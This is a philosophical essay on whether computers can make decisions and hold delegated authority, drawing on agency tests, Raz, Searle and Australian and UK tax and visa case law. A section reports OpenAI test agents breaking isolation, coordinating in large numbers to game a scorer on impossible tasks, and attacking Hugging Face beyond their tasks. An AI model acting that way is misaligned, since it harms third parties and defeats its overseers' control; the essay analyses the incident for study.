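*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

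Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose someone makes the ice so bad that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four. The two chances change places. A mouse that has had enough tries to discover this will start choosing left, and so it passes the test.

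The method includes a further check, in which the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. Moving the cheese should then not change the mouse's choice. If the choice still changed whenever the cheese moved, the mouse would be responding to the cheese for some reason other than getting it.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the device on in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the trained system generally does not once its parameters are frozen. This partly supports the manager, since it suggests that simple machines get much of their direction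 from the people who make them.

Samuel's checkers program is harder to classify. If a new rule forbade kings to move backward, the program would go on planning backward moves, much as the thermostat goes on cooling the room. But if someone corrected the part that lists the legal moves, the rest could stay as it was. The program would then look ahead, reach different positions and often choose a different move, and in its learning mode it would also revise its weights. Whether the program is more like the mouse or the thermostat depends on whether this correction counts as giving it information or rebuilding it. I would put it nearer to the mouse, because a human player would also need to be told about the rule.

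Suppose the bank tells the employee who confirms everything that it has changed its forms, and that her signature on a refusal now grants the loan. If she still signs every form, what happens to the applicants plays no part in why she signs. She might stop at once if signing would get her fired, so she is an agent and she decides to sign, but she isn't deciding who gets a loan. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between the influence a decision happens to have on something and influence directed at it.

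A colleague of hers also confirms everything, but only because she compared the model's record with her own last year and found the model's better. If she heard that the bank had replaced the model, she would start reading files again. Her share is also 0, but her reliance on the model depends on what it does for the bank and its applicants. She chose a rule instead of deciding each case, but unlike the first employee, she is ready to decide a case herself.

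*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a difficulty for the test. The method needs a model that lists both ordinary facts, such as where the mouse is, and the mechanisms that connect them, such as how slippery the ice is. But the method doesn't define a mechanism, and essentially the same model can be written with or without them. For a case built like the mouse's, the method finds an agent in one version and none in the other. In the employee's case, whoever draws up the model has to choose to treat the effect of her signature as something that could have been different, which seems reasonable. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method identifies the right agents also assumes that agents always choose what best serves their goals, and tired employees don't always do that.

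### Workers who explain what the system decided

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they dealt with at work. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the study calls management, which included crew members at a chain where a program scheduled their shifts.

The objection from use fits the hospitals well. Physicians there treated the system's output as a suggestion, and a radiologist said that he and his colleagues "make the final call".

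At the banks, automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans, and staff passed the result on to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one banker, who added that she hadn't made the decision. A loan officer could not tell two friends in very similar situations why one got a loan and the other didn't. Two branch managers recalled applicants whose bankruptcies were related to medical insurance or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had not properly accounted for this, but they had little means of recording an exception or changing the result.

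These two have roughly the same job as the manager who says that his bank decides and merely uses a program. They were present and knew the customers, and by their own account the system made the decisions. The objector can point to someone higher up who chose the system, but that person didn't decide on the loans, just as the voters didn't decide on the treaty. Lee and colleagues write that authority in these cases lay with the system, meaning that the system issued the decision. This leaves open whether a bank can give a program the right to do so.

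Even people who are free to reject a recommendation may seldom do it. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that his team usually goes along with the AI's recommendation "unless someone has a very strong reason to push back", and that anyone who disagrees has to explain himself to the team. Because only disagreement has to be justified, a reviewer's share of the decision could shrink towards 0 even if she is diligent and allowed to object. By contrast, one of the crew members said that he and the others followed the scheduling system for a while after someone had come to check on them, and then went back to doing what they wanted.

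Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and "usually" is one man's impression. Lee and colleagues didn't interview the people who chose the systems or the customers. All five finance workers used the same kind of system, so the study can't separate the effects of the system's role from those of working in a bank.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No one seems to have wanted them to do this, whereas the banks wanted somebody or something to decide on loans.

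*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand records of what individual agents did and wrote.

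OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack grew out of this search and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. One agent did much of the coordinating and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments between agents. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks.

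People at OpenAI decided to run the tests, chose the tasks and set up the isolation that failed. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was not aware of the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI has written of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

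OpenAI may deserve blame for overlooking warning signs, but that doesn't mean it decided what its models did, just as a farmer who leaves a gate open hasn't decided where his cattle will go. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that safeguards the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe.

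Entropy helps little with a single event in which no person stood between the agents' choices and the attack. The causal test is more promising. The agents had already found a simpler way to cheat, but they expected the scorer to check how they got their answers and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check. So the agents' behaviour seems to have depended on the consequences they expected, even though they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained system with fixed parameters generally fails the test, but a language model can respond to what it reads during a run even if its parameters don't change.

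To apply the test properly, someone would have to tell the agents that nobody was checking and see whether they still attacked. Without that experiment, the evidence is mostly the agents' written reasoning, which may not show why they attacked. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

In Moor's broad sense of a decision, the agents look like decision makers, because they compared several ways of getting past the scorer and pursued some of them. A follower of Searle will deny this, and he can consistently say that nobody decided to attack Hugging Face. The case is harder for the objection from use, which requires that a human was using the agents to decide on the attack. The agents did make a decision in the narrow sense, so it doesn't help the objector to say that they malfunctioned and yielded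 none. If his reason for not calling it a decision is that no human was using the agents to make it, then his claim that a human user is always involved is true only by definition.

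## Whether a computer can hold the authority to decide

Nobody had authorised OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and some people will think this matters more than whether the agents compared their options. People often use "the decision maker" to mean whoever is entitled to settle a matter. Suppose a hotel's night porter compares the cooks and tells the worst one that he is fired. The porter has found the options, evaluated them and chosen, but the cook still has a job because porters can't fire cooks. If a computer can't hold authority, then by this standard it can't decide anything, even if it is as conscious and clever as anyone.

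### Ability and power

Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. He says power involves having the authority and being in the appropriate situation. A president lost in a forest without a phone, for example, keeps her authority but can't use it. Leaving the situation aside, there are four possible combinations: both ability and authority, ability alone, authority alone, or neither.

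| | Has the authority | Lacks the authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the ability** | A sitting president | A capable citizen |
| **Lacks the ability** | An infant king | A coin |

Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before he was a year old. He held royal authority even though he was too young to understand a treaty, and a council governed in his name.

Moor uses the example of a president to show that something can be a decision maker even when people use it to decide. The example doesn't answer someone who says that the decision maker is whoever holds authority, and that computers can't hold it. This objector may grant that a program compares loan applicants better than any banker, and still claim that it will always be like a citizen who is capable of deciding but has no authority to. Moor says that we can delegate decision-making power to computers, but the election of a president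 doesn't show this, since a president is a person. Whether Moor is right depends on what authority is.

### Authority as a status

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle described "status functions", which things can perform only because people collectively accept that they have a certain status. A line of stones, unlike a high wall, keeps people out only if they accept it as a boundary. Searle's formula is that X counts as Y in context C. A piece of paper counts as a five-pound note, and a woman who has won an election and taken an oath counts as president. The formula doesn't require X to have a mind, so it seems to let a computer count as an office holder even if Searle was right, in his Chinese room argument, that computers understand nothing.

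Some electoral laws already make the outcome of a mindless process binding. In January 2018, officials in Virginia settled a tied election to the state's House of Delegates by drawing one of two names from a bowl, and the result gave the winner's party control of the chamber. If authority is only a recognised status that makes an outcome binding, a legislature can give it to a computer as easily as to a random draw.

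But the law may have given the authority to the officials, not the bowl, and required them to declare whichever name they drew. A five-pound note also has a status, but the power to buy things with it belongs to whoever holds it. In the same way, a lending program's output might bind the bank while the bank kept all the authority. Searle's formula allows either description.

If holding authority is only a matter of status, and whoever holds it is the decision maker, then Henry VI, who became king of England as a baby, was already making decisions about war with France. This is a good reason not to define deciding by status alone.

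Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, ask whether an AI system can be an author of law. They describe a case from Porto Alegre, Brazil, where a city councillor revealed in November 2023 that ChatGPT had used his 49-word prompt to write an entire act, which the 35-member council then adopted. He had hidden the act's origin because he thought the proposal would otherwise never have come to a vote.

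Rabanos and Spaić hold that ChatGPT has no intentions, and they argue from its ability to produce legal text that law can exist without an intention behind it. The example supports only the narrower conclusion that the text of a law can be written without one. ChatGPT had no authority, and its text became law because people with authority voted for it. Those people presumably intended to pass the act, even if they didn't know who or what had written it. A stronger example would be a constitution under which ChatGPT's drafts became law without a vote. No country has such a constitution, but nothing in the status account rules one out.

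### Authority that has to be justified

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes the problem as how subjecting one's will to another's could be justified. He answers that authorities should serve the people they direct. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, sets out Raz's main test, the normal justification thesis. Under this test, someone has legitimate authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons yourself.

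Raz adds that directives should depend on those same reasons, and should replace your own weighing of them rather than be one more thing to weigh. The Tel Aviv experiment with rectangles shows why replacement can matter. The classifier was right 87 percent of the time. A player who was right 69 percent of the time alone, and who overruled the classifier in a random half of their disagreements, would be right (69 + 87) ÷ 2 = 78 percent of the time. That is nine points lower than if she always deferred.

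So a machine can apparently meet Raz's main test without having a mind. But the classifier only gave students a reason to believe that an item was defective. Cyr calls this theoretical authority and distinguishes it from practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. For example, a doctor may know what you should do about your knee but have no authority to order you to do it.

Being right more often doesn't seem to be enough for practical authority, at least in politics. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. An economist who would set better taxes than the legislature isn't entitled to send out tax bills, and neither is a program that would do better than the economist.

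Raz's account also requires that the people under an authority be able to form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. She criticises Raz for relying on this condition. If he is right to include it, a secret program would lack legitimate authority over people who couldn't find out how well it worked, even if it worked perfectly.

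These conditions concern the results of obeying and what people can know about those results, but others concern the holder of authority. Rabanos and Spaić take from Raz that an authority must be able to communicate its directives, and that people must be able to tell what a directive requires without weighing the reasons again. They add that the authority must be able to issue directives. A program that prints "refused" can meet all these conditions. But on their first definition of authority, the holder also intends its statements to give others a special kind of reason to act, and a follower of Searle will deny that a program intends anything.

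Some writers also think that whoever holds authority must answer for the result. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that systems that can't bear responsibility can't provide the accountability that makes certain government decisions legitimate, however good their outputs are. This would exclude computers from authority over those decisions as long as they can't be responsible for anything.

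The demand for accountability would exclude Henry VI, who couldn't answer for anything, although his subjects accepted that he was king. A corrupt judge decides for bad reasons and hides them, yet her sentences bind people until a higher court overturns them. It makes more sense to say that rules and recognition settle who holds authority, while Raz's test and the demand for accountability bear on who should hold it. If so, the objector may be right that computers shouldn't have authority, but is wrong that they can't have it.

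### What delegation takes

A manager going on holiday asks her deputy to approve loans of up to £20,000. The deputy agrees and understands the limit, and the manager can take the power back whenever she likes. If delegation needs all of this and computers can't supply it, Moor's claim that we can delegate power to computers is doubtful.

To hold the authority to decide, a computer needs to get it from someone who has it. If a landlord has no right to read his tenants' letters, he can't give a program the right to read them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that researchers have written a great deal about whether automated decisions are fair, and much less about why the people who control the systems are entitled to make those decisions.

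The deputy's acceptance matters because it gives him a duty. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which is about controlling what AI agents may access, starts from a legal definition in which a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate is responsible for performing it, and a third party is entitled to the performance. If the deputy agrees to handle the loans and then neglects them, he has let people down. A lending program hasn't agreed to anything, so although it can receive the power to commit the bank's money, the duty to treat applicants properly stays with the bank.

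*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation, to humans or AI, as involving a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. If computers can't be accountable, they can't receive all of these, but they can still receive authority, which is the part Moor was discussing.

Limits on a delegate's authority can work even when the delegate doesn't understand them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that lets a user, Alice, authorize an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The credential names Alice as its issuer and the agent as the only party that can use it, and she can cancel it early. As the agent's owner, Alice remains responsible for it. A credential like this could stop a $60,000 trade even if the agent didn't understand why the limit was $50,000.

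Vaguer limits are harder to enforce. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that people give agents vague instructions, and so hand over both the work and considerable authority over how to do it. No credential can check whether an investment is "sensible for someone near retirement", so Alice has to rely on the agent's interpretation. It is also not enough for an agent to recognise a limit, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

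*Overlaying Governance* allows an agent to pass part of its authority to another agent, either for a narrower range of actions or only under certain conditions, such as while it is working inside a company's network. Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains of delegation. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain. The last agent may then act in a person's name in a way that neither that person nor the agent they chose intended.

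*Delegation Rights* (2026) holds that delegation to an AI agent is valid only while the user continues to authorise it. She should be able to withdraw the agent's authority without closing her account, and withdrawal should stop any pending action. Otherwise, on this view, the arrangement begins to resemble a transfer of the account.

Requiring authority to be revocable is sensible for personal accounts, but authority doesn't always have to be revocable. Two companies may agree that an arbitrator will settle their dispute, and that neither can withdraw once she has begun. She has authority over the dispute because they gave up the right to take it back. The case for requiring revocability is stronger with computers, because a program, unlike an arbitrator who takes bribes, has no career to lose. That is a reason not to give computers irrevocable authority, but it doesn't show that doing so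 is impossible.

Governments have long delegated decisions they can't foresee. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) looks for lessons in American administrative law, which starts from the premise that Congress can create agencies with the power to make rules and judge cases in pursuit of stated objectives. Such an agency is a closer model for an AI agent than Alice's spending limit, because it has to interpret its objectives. But Congress can summon an agency's head to explain a rule, and so far it has delegated to bodies made up of people.

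*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems already exercise delegated authority, because institutions are giving them discretion as well as processing tasks. An institution can repair a failed database and keep its authority, but the paper argues that when a system that functions as the decision maker fails, the failure damages the legitimacy of the decision itself. The paper calls AI's authority derivative because it comes from somebody else. Derivative authority can still be real, since a president's authority also comes from others.

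### The page from 1979

The best-known argument against giving computers authority is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". It comes from a single sheet of paper that people usually attribute to IBM.

The evidence for this is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reports that a photograph of the page seems to have first appeared on Twitter in February 2017. The person who posted it said that it came from internal IBM training in 1979, and later said that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. *AI decision-making*, Bonderud's article on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but this adds little if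 IBM's archivist can't find the manual. The page may well be genuine, but nothing shows that it was ever company policy.

People who have studied the photograph have also made out some text showing through the paper. If they have read it correctly, it says a computer has whatever authority its social environment gives it, but no accountability. Whoever wrote that thought computers could hold authority and saw this as the danger.

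The visible argument needs a further premise.

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Only something that can be held accountable should make management decisions.
3. So a computer must never make a management decision.

The conclusion is a prohibition, and there is little point in prohibiting what can't happen, so it seems to presuppose that computers can make decisions. It could also be read more cautiously, as telling managers never to let a computer's output stand as their decision, which doesn't presuppose that computers decide. Neither reading shows that computers can't make decisions.

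The first premise is disputed. The philosopher Trystan Goetze defends it in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) with the example of a loan. An applicant refused by a financial adviser can ask for the adviser's reasons, object that they are biased, and complain to a supervisor. The applicant usually can't do this with a program, which responds only to the inputs it was built to take. Goetze adds that greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because even the most accurate system may make mistakes, and someone needs to be accountable for them.

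In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley replies that people already hold computers to much higher standards than human beings, and can monitor and correct them more easily. He thinks computers do escape social punishment, but that this punishment is only a means to a goal. He has a point about correction, since a bank can replace every copy of a faulty program more easily than it can rid its loan officers of prejudice. But Goetze's applicant wants a person to give her reasons and admit that the bank was wrong, and fixing the program helps the next applicant more than it helps her.

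The second premise is weaker than the first. If the manager agrees to answer for every refusal, somebody is accountable for the program's decisions even though the program isn't. Anyone who defends the argument has to explain why this isn't good enough.

### Decisions that trace back to a person

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, thinks it is sometimes good enough. Her argument depends on distinguishing original decisions, which need independent and often creative thinking, from derivative decisions, which apply or conform to original ones. A sport's governing body makes an original decision when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative decisions when applying them.

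One of Alrawashdeh's examples is a nurse who sorts emergency patients by following a hospital's guidelines. A woman in her early twenties arrives with chest pain. The guidelines put her low in the queue because she is young and female, and she has a heart attack while waiting. It may be nobody's fault, since even the best guidelines will fail some patients. But if the guidelines were bad, Alrawashdeh argues, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse who applied them correctly.

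A computer could take the nurse's place without making it harder to assign blame, but if it wrote the guidelines, Alrawashdeh thinks nobody would be to blame. She follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in connecting responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which make sense only towards moral agents. For example, someone can resent a man who punches her, but not a cat that bites her. Alrawashdeh thinks a computer could be a moral agent only if it were conscious and felt pleasure, pain and emotions, because otherwise it couldn't understand why killing or torture is wrong. She concludes that computers should make only decisions that trace back to a person who is willing to take responsibility for them.

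Alrawashdeh's argument gives people more to do than Moor's, which reserved only basic goals and values for them. Rules for sorting patients aren't basic values, but somebody has to think independently to write them. Like the page from 1979, though, her argument is about what computers ought to decide, and she calls both kinds decisions.

The distinction works best when the rules are detailed. Alrawashdeh admits that the line is often blurred and that many decisions mix the two kinds. If a bank tells a language model to lend responsibly, and the model refuses the applicant who gave up work to care for her father, its decision is derivative in form. But the instruction doesn't cover her situation, so responsibility for the refusal doesn't trace back to the instruction the way responsibility for the nurse's decision traces back to the guidelines. The bank can still accept responsibility, but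 it would be answering for a judgment that none of its staff made.

### What people have to keep

In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik tries to determine how much authority to decide people can hand over to computers. He distinguishes six senses of "responsible", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists by name.

| Sense of "responsible" | An example from a bank |
|---|---|
| Causal | A power cut is responsible for a delay in sending letters |
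| Functional role | The scoring program is responsible for ranking applicants |
| Moral accountability | The manager has to answer for an unfair refusal |
| Honorific | Customers praise the bank as a responsible lender |
| Role | A loan officer is responsible for checking identities |
| Oversight | A director is responsible for making sure that the whole arrangement works |

Kuflik asks how much of a role, in either the functional sense or the ordinary one, accountable people could responsibly give to a computer without keeping oversight. He answers that they can reasonably defer to greater expertise, "whether human or cybernetic", but not give up background oversight. They must check from time to time whether the expert is doing what they authorised it to do, and be ready to revoke its authority.

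Kuflik's reason is that people build computers and people make mistakes, not that the hardware is unreliable. He adds that human fallibility does more harm when people rely on programs so heavily that they lose touch with the experience the programs were based on. For example, a bank that dismissed its loan officers ten years ago can still switch off its program, but it may have nobody left who can judge whether to do so.

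People can oversee a computer without being able to overrule its every decision. The philosopher John Ladd argued in 1989 that people must always be able to take back control where a computer's error could be disastrous. Moor's imaginary cars are a counterexample, because more people die when passengers take over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kuflik distinguishes overriding a computer case by case from overriding it through periodic reviews, and compares balancing the two to how we treat experts such as doctors. Moor's passengers could therefore ride without a steering wheel, as long as somebody studied the accident figures and could take the cars off the road. This fits Moor's view that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why it should be making the decision.

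Kuflik also thinks that some tasks are inappropriate to delegate to anyone, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving the daily crossword. This limit applies to delegating to people as well as to computers. A man who sends his secretary to buy his wife's birthday present has much the same problem as one who asks a chatbot to choose it.

### Working under someone else's authority

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents, but denies that they act independently. A self-driving car pursues a goal, responds to what its sensors detect and follows traffic rules. It also defers to a supervisor, either the person in the car or the engineers who monitor and update it. It can't discuss its reasons or defend its actions against criticism, so Nyholm doesn't count it as a responsible agent.

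He compares the car to a small child. When a child plays with her toys while her parents watch, she is acting on her own, because playing was her idea. When a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, the two are working together, even if she does most of the raking. The car is like the child raking leaves, because it didn't decide to go to the grocery store and somebody else can stop it.

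Nyholm gives the example of a bank robbery that an adult plans and supervises while a child carries the gun. The child does most of the work, but we blame the adult. Nyholm thinks that humans are often responsible for what machines do in a similar way, although it can be hard to say which human has the adult's role. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". When one of Google's cars hit a bus that year, Google accepted some of the responsibility. If a traveller chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there, each has authority over a different part of the journey.

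This describes many machines well, but a subordinate can have authority while working under someone else's. A constable takes orders from her sergeant and can still order a driver to stop. A lower court decides cases even though a higher court can reverse it. So even if Nyholm is right about who supervises whom, a computer could still hold authority that its supervisors had given it.

Nyholm's account also depends on how closely people supervise the machine. In one of his military cases, the officers set the robot's goals and stop using it if it doesn't achieve them. This is closer to Kuflik's periodic review than to a parent watching a child rake leaves. A bank that checks its program's results once a quarter supervises no more closely than those officers do. Nyholm excludes machines that people can neither control nor stop, and says these may need a different account. The attack on Hugging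 Face was at least partly such a case, since OpenAI didn't know about it.

Moor wrote that delegating decision-making power means delegating control, but control can also pass to a computer without anyone delegating it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from practical influence, and notes that a system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, or may influence the person who is entitled to decide. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that AI systems may acquire informal authority because people believe the systems are more competent, even where their formal authority is limited. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* adds that the better a system performs, the less any human authority can meaningfully second-guess it.

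A bank employee who confirms every recommendation a model makes has the formal authority to decide. The model still has most of the control, although nobody gave it authority. An institution could formally give the model authority with a rule that its refusals are final. It could instead treat a computer's output as the decision of an official who never saw the case, as some statutes do.

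## Where the law locates the decision

Judges often have to settle who refused a loan, a question philosophers can leave open. Someone who wants to cancel a penalty, or hold a tax office to its promise, may have to show that there was a decision and that the right person made it. Courts and legislatures have used several tests, and the same computer-generated letter can count as a decision under one test but not another.

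### A conclusion in somebody's mind

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72. About $821,000 of this was tax for four years in which he had not filed his returns on time, and about $335,000 was interest on the late tax. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer spoke to Pintarich and noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered his request about the interest. The officer then keyed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter, which was sent from another location without the officer having read it.

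The letter said that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on the last day. Taken at face value, the letter meant that the office had cancelled almost $318,000. But the office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued in court that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't use it again.

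All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, nevertheless held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. They required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses the conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He had the authority to decide, but he wrongly believed that a senior colleague had to approve any cancellation of more than $75,000.

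The two judges took their test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal member who signed his decision on the day further arguments arrived. The question there was whether he could still change his mind. Nobody doubted that he had thought about the case, so the earlier judge did not need to consider whether there could be a decision without thought. Moshinsky and Derrington admitted that the issue before them was different and that the test might not suit every issue, but they saw no reason not to apply it to the interest charged to Pintarich.

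Justice Kerr dissented, holding that whether there is a decision depends on the circumstances, especially whether the officials followed their agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. The officer was doing his job, had the authority, and caused the letter to go out. Authority mattered to Kerr, who said that people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. He compared the officer to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking. The tax office could not have disowned that letter by saying that the official had meant something else. A court's order is also a decision, even if it doesn't express what the judge intended.

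Kerr also relied on a case in which two organisations had applied to the Shire of Broome to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The shire granted one application, and a court held that by doing so it had decided to refuse the other, whether or not anybody had thought about refusing it. The majority replied that the facts were unusual and that the case was about the right to a review.

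Kerr said the requirement of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He pointed out that Australian government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and that people became involved only if someone asked for a review.

However, Pintarich's letter is a poor example of an automated decision. The template system put text and figures into a letter without assessing why he had paid late or whether it would be fair to cancel the interest. So in Moor's broad sense, neither the officer nor the computer decided to cancel it, and the majority's result was right by that standard.

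Their reason would exclude much more than this letter. Suppose a program had compared Pintarich's explanation with the statute's conditions, found that he met them, and sent the same letter. If only minds have mental processes, and computers have no minds, there would still have been no decision. A taxpayer whom such a program turned down might then have no decision to challenge. Kerr's test avoids this, but it would also let an office decide by drawing lots, as long as that was its normal practice and the letters looked official. His test helps determine which letters people may rely on, but passing it doesn't show that anyone or anything evaluated the case.

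The High Court refused permission for a further appeal on 17 October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's ruling stood. The majority thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often, but Kerr doubted it. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the system did not let the officer change the letter's text or interest calculation. This makes him less like someone who signs a letter without reading it. But the tax office chose the system, so it is hard to see why Pintarich should have borne the cost of its mistake.

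### Decisions that a minister is taken to have made

A legislature can specify in advance whose decision it will be, so that no one has to look for a mental process. Australia did this for visas with section 495A of the Migration Act 1958, which Parliament added in 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*.

Australian migration law lets the minister arrange to use computer programs, "under the Minister's control", for any purpose for which the minister may or must make a decision under that law. The minister "is taken to have" made any decision that such a program makes. The immigration department explained these provisions in the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), after a senator asked what legal authority it had for relying on a computer program to invite people to apply for visas.

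This wording counts somewhat against the objection from use, which says that whoever uses a program to decide makes the decision. If that were right, the minister would already have decided on every visa the program grants, and Parliament wouldn't have needed to treat those decisions as the minister's. Lawyers normally write "is taken to have" when they want a court to treat something as true whether or not it is. But they also write such clauses just to prevent arguments, so the wording is only weak evidence that Parliament thought the minister hadn't really decided.

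The section does show that the law can assign authority for a decision to someone who does not carry out the process. The minister may never have heard of the applicant, but an applicant who wants to challenge the result can still name an official in court. Australian social security law has a similar rule. Its heading, given in HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), states that the secretary of the department may arrange for the use of computer programs "to make decisions".

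In migration law, section 495B lets the minister replace a decision that a malfunctioning program made, but only with one more favourable to the applicant. If a similar rule had covered Pintarich's interest, the tax office could not have used it to take back the benefit of the letter.

The department told The Koala News (*Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*) that it had used computer-assisted processing for more than 20 years, including for decisions to grant visas, but that a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one. Section 495A doesn't require this distinction. Presumably the department thinks people who are refused a visa have a stronger claim to a human's attention than people who are granted one.

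### Penalties without an officer

British tax law caused the opposite problem, because Parliament had given the power to an authorised officer. Section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970 lets that officer impose a penalty of whatever amount is correct or appropriate "in his opinion".

In a UK case about a late tax return, the judge, Richard Thomas, held that a "flesh and blood human being" had to decide to impose the penalty, although a computer could then carry out that person's instructions (Ross Martin, *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*). Khan Properties, a small company, should have filed the return by 31 March 2017, but it arrived on 16 May, after HMRC, the UK's tax authority, had sent a penalty notice. Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports that the notice contained the words "I attach" and named a department, "CT Services", but no officer. HMRC's own manual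 showed that its system issued such penalties automatically.

The company therefore won, and the judge added that it would have won anyway because it had reasonably relied on its accountant. PwC's *Penalties for late filing of returns* notes that the judge contrasted the tax rules with social security law, where Parliament had specifically provided for computers.

A year later, in *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), a company appealed to the First-tier Tribunal against three penalties, of £250, £500 and £1,000, for late returns about agency workers. Judge Nigel Popplewell ordered HMRC to tell him who had decided on the penalties, and when and how. HMRC answered that it could not name anyone because its computer systems had issued the penalties automatically. The judge cancelled them, writing that the authorised officer "is a real officer", not a computer or HMRC itself.

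The last four words matter most for the objection from use. HMRC owned the system, set its policy and used it to collect penalties, so if using a computer to decide were enough, HMRC would have decided. Even that would not have met the requirement, because Parliament had given the power to an officer. For some other penalties the statute uses the words "HMRC decide", and HMRC had argued in an earlier case that this wording doesn't require a particular officer to decide. The wording shows whom Parliament had authorised, but very little about what computers can do.

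HMRC wanted to keep sending notices automatically, and the government changed the law. Under section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, HMRC may do anything that an officer can do under tax law, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same effect. Courts must treat the section as always having been in force. Taxpayers who had won on this point before 11 March 2020 still benefit from those rulings, unless a court had overturned them by then.

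HMRC's *Automated Decisions* (2019), a note about the planned change, explains that HMRC automates routine tasks where deciding each case individually would be impractical, expensive or unnecessary. This suggests that nobody decides to penalise a particular late filer. Parliament sets a penalty, and people at HMRC arrange for a computer, rather than an official, to find the late returns and apply the same penalty to each.

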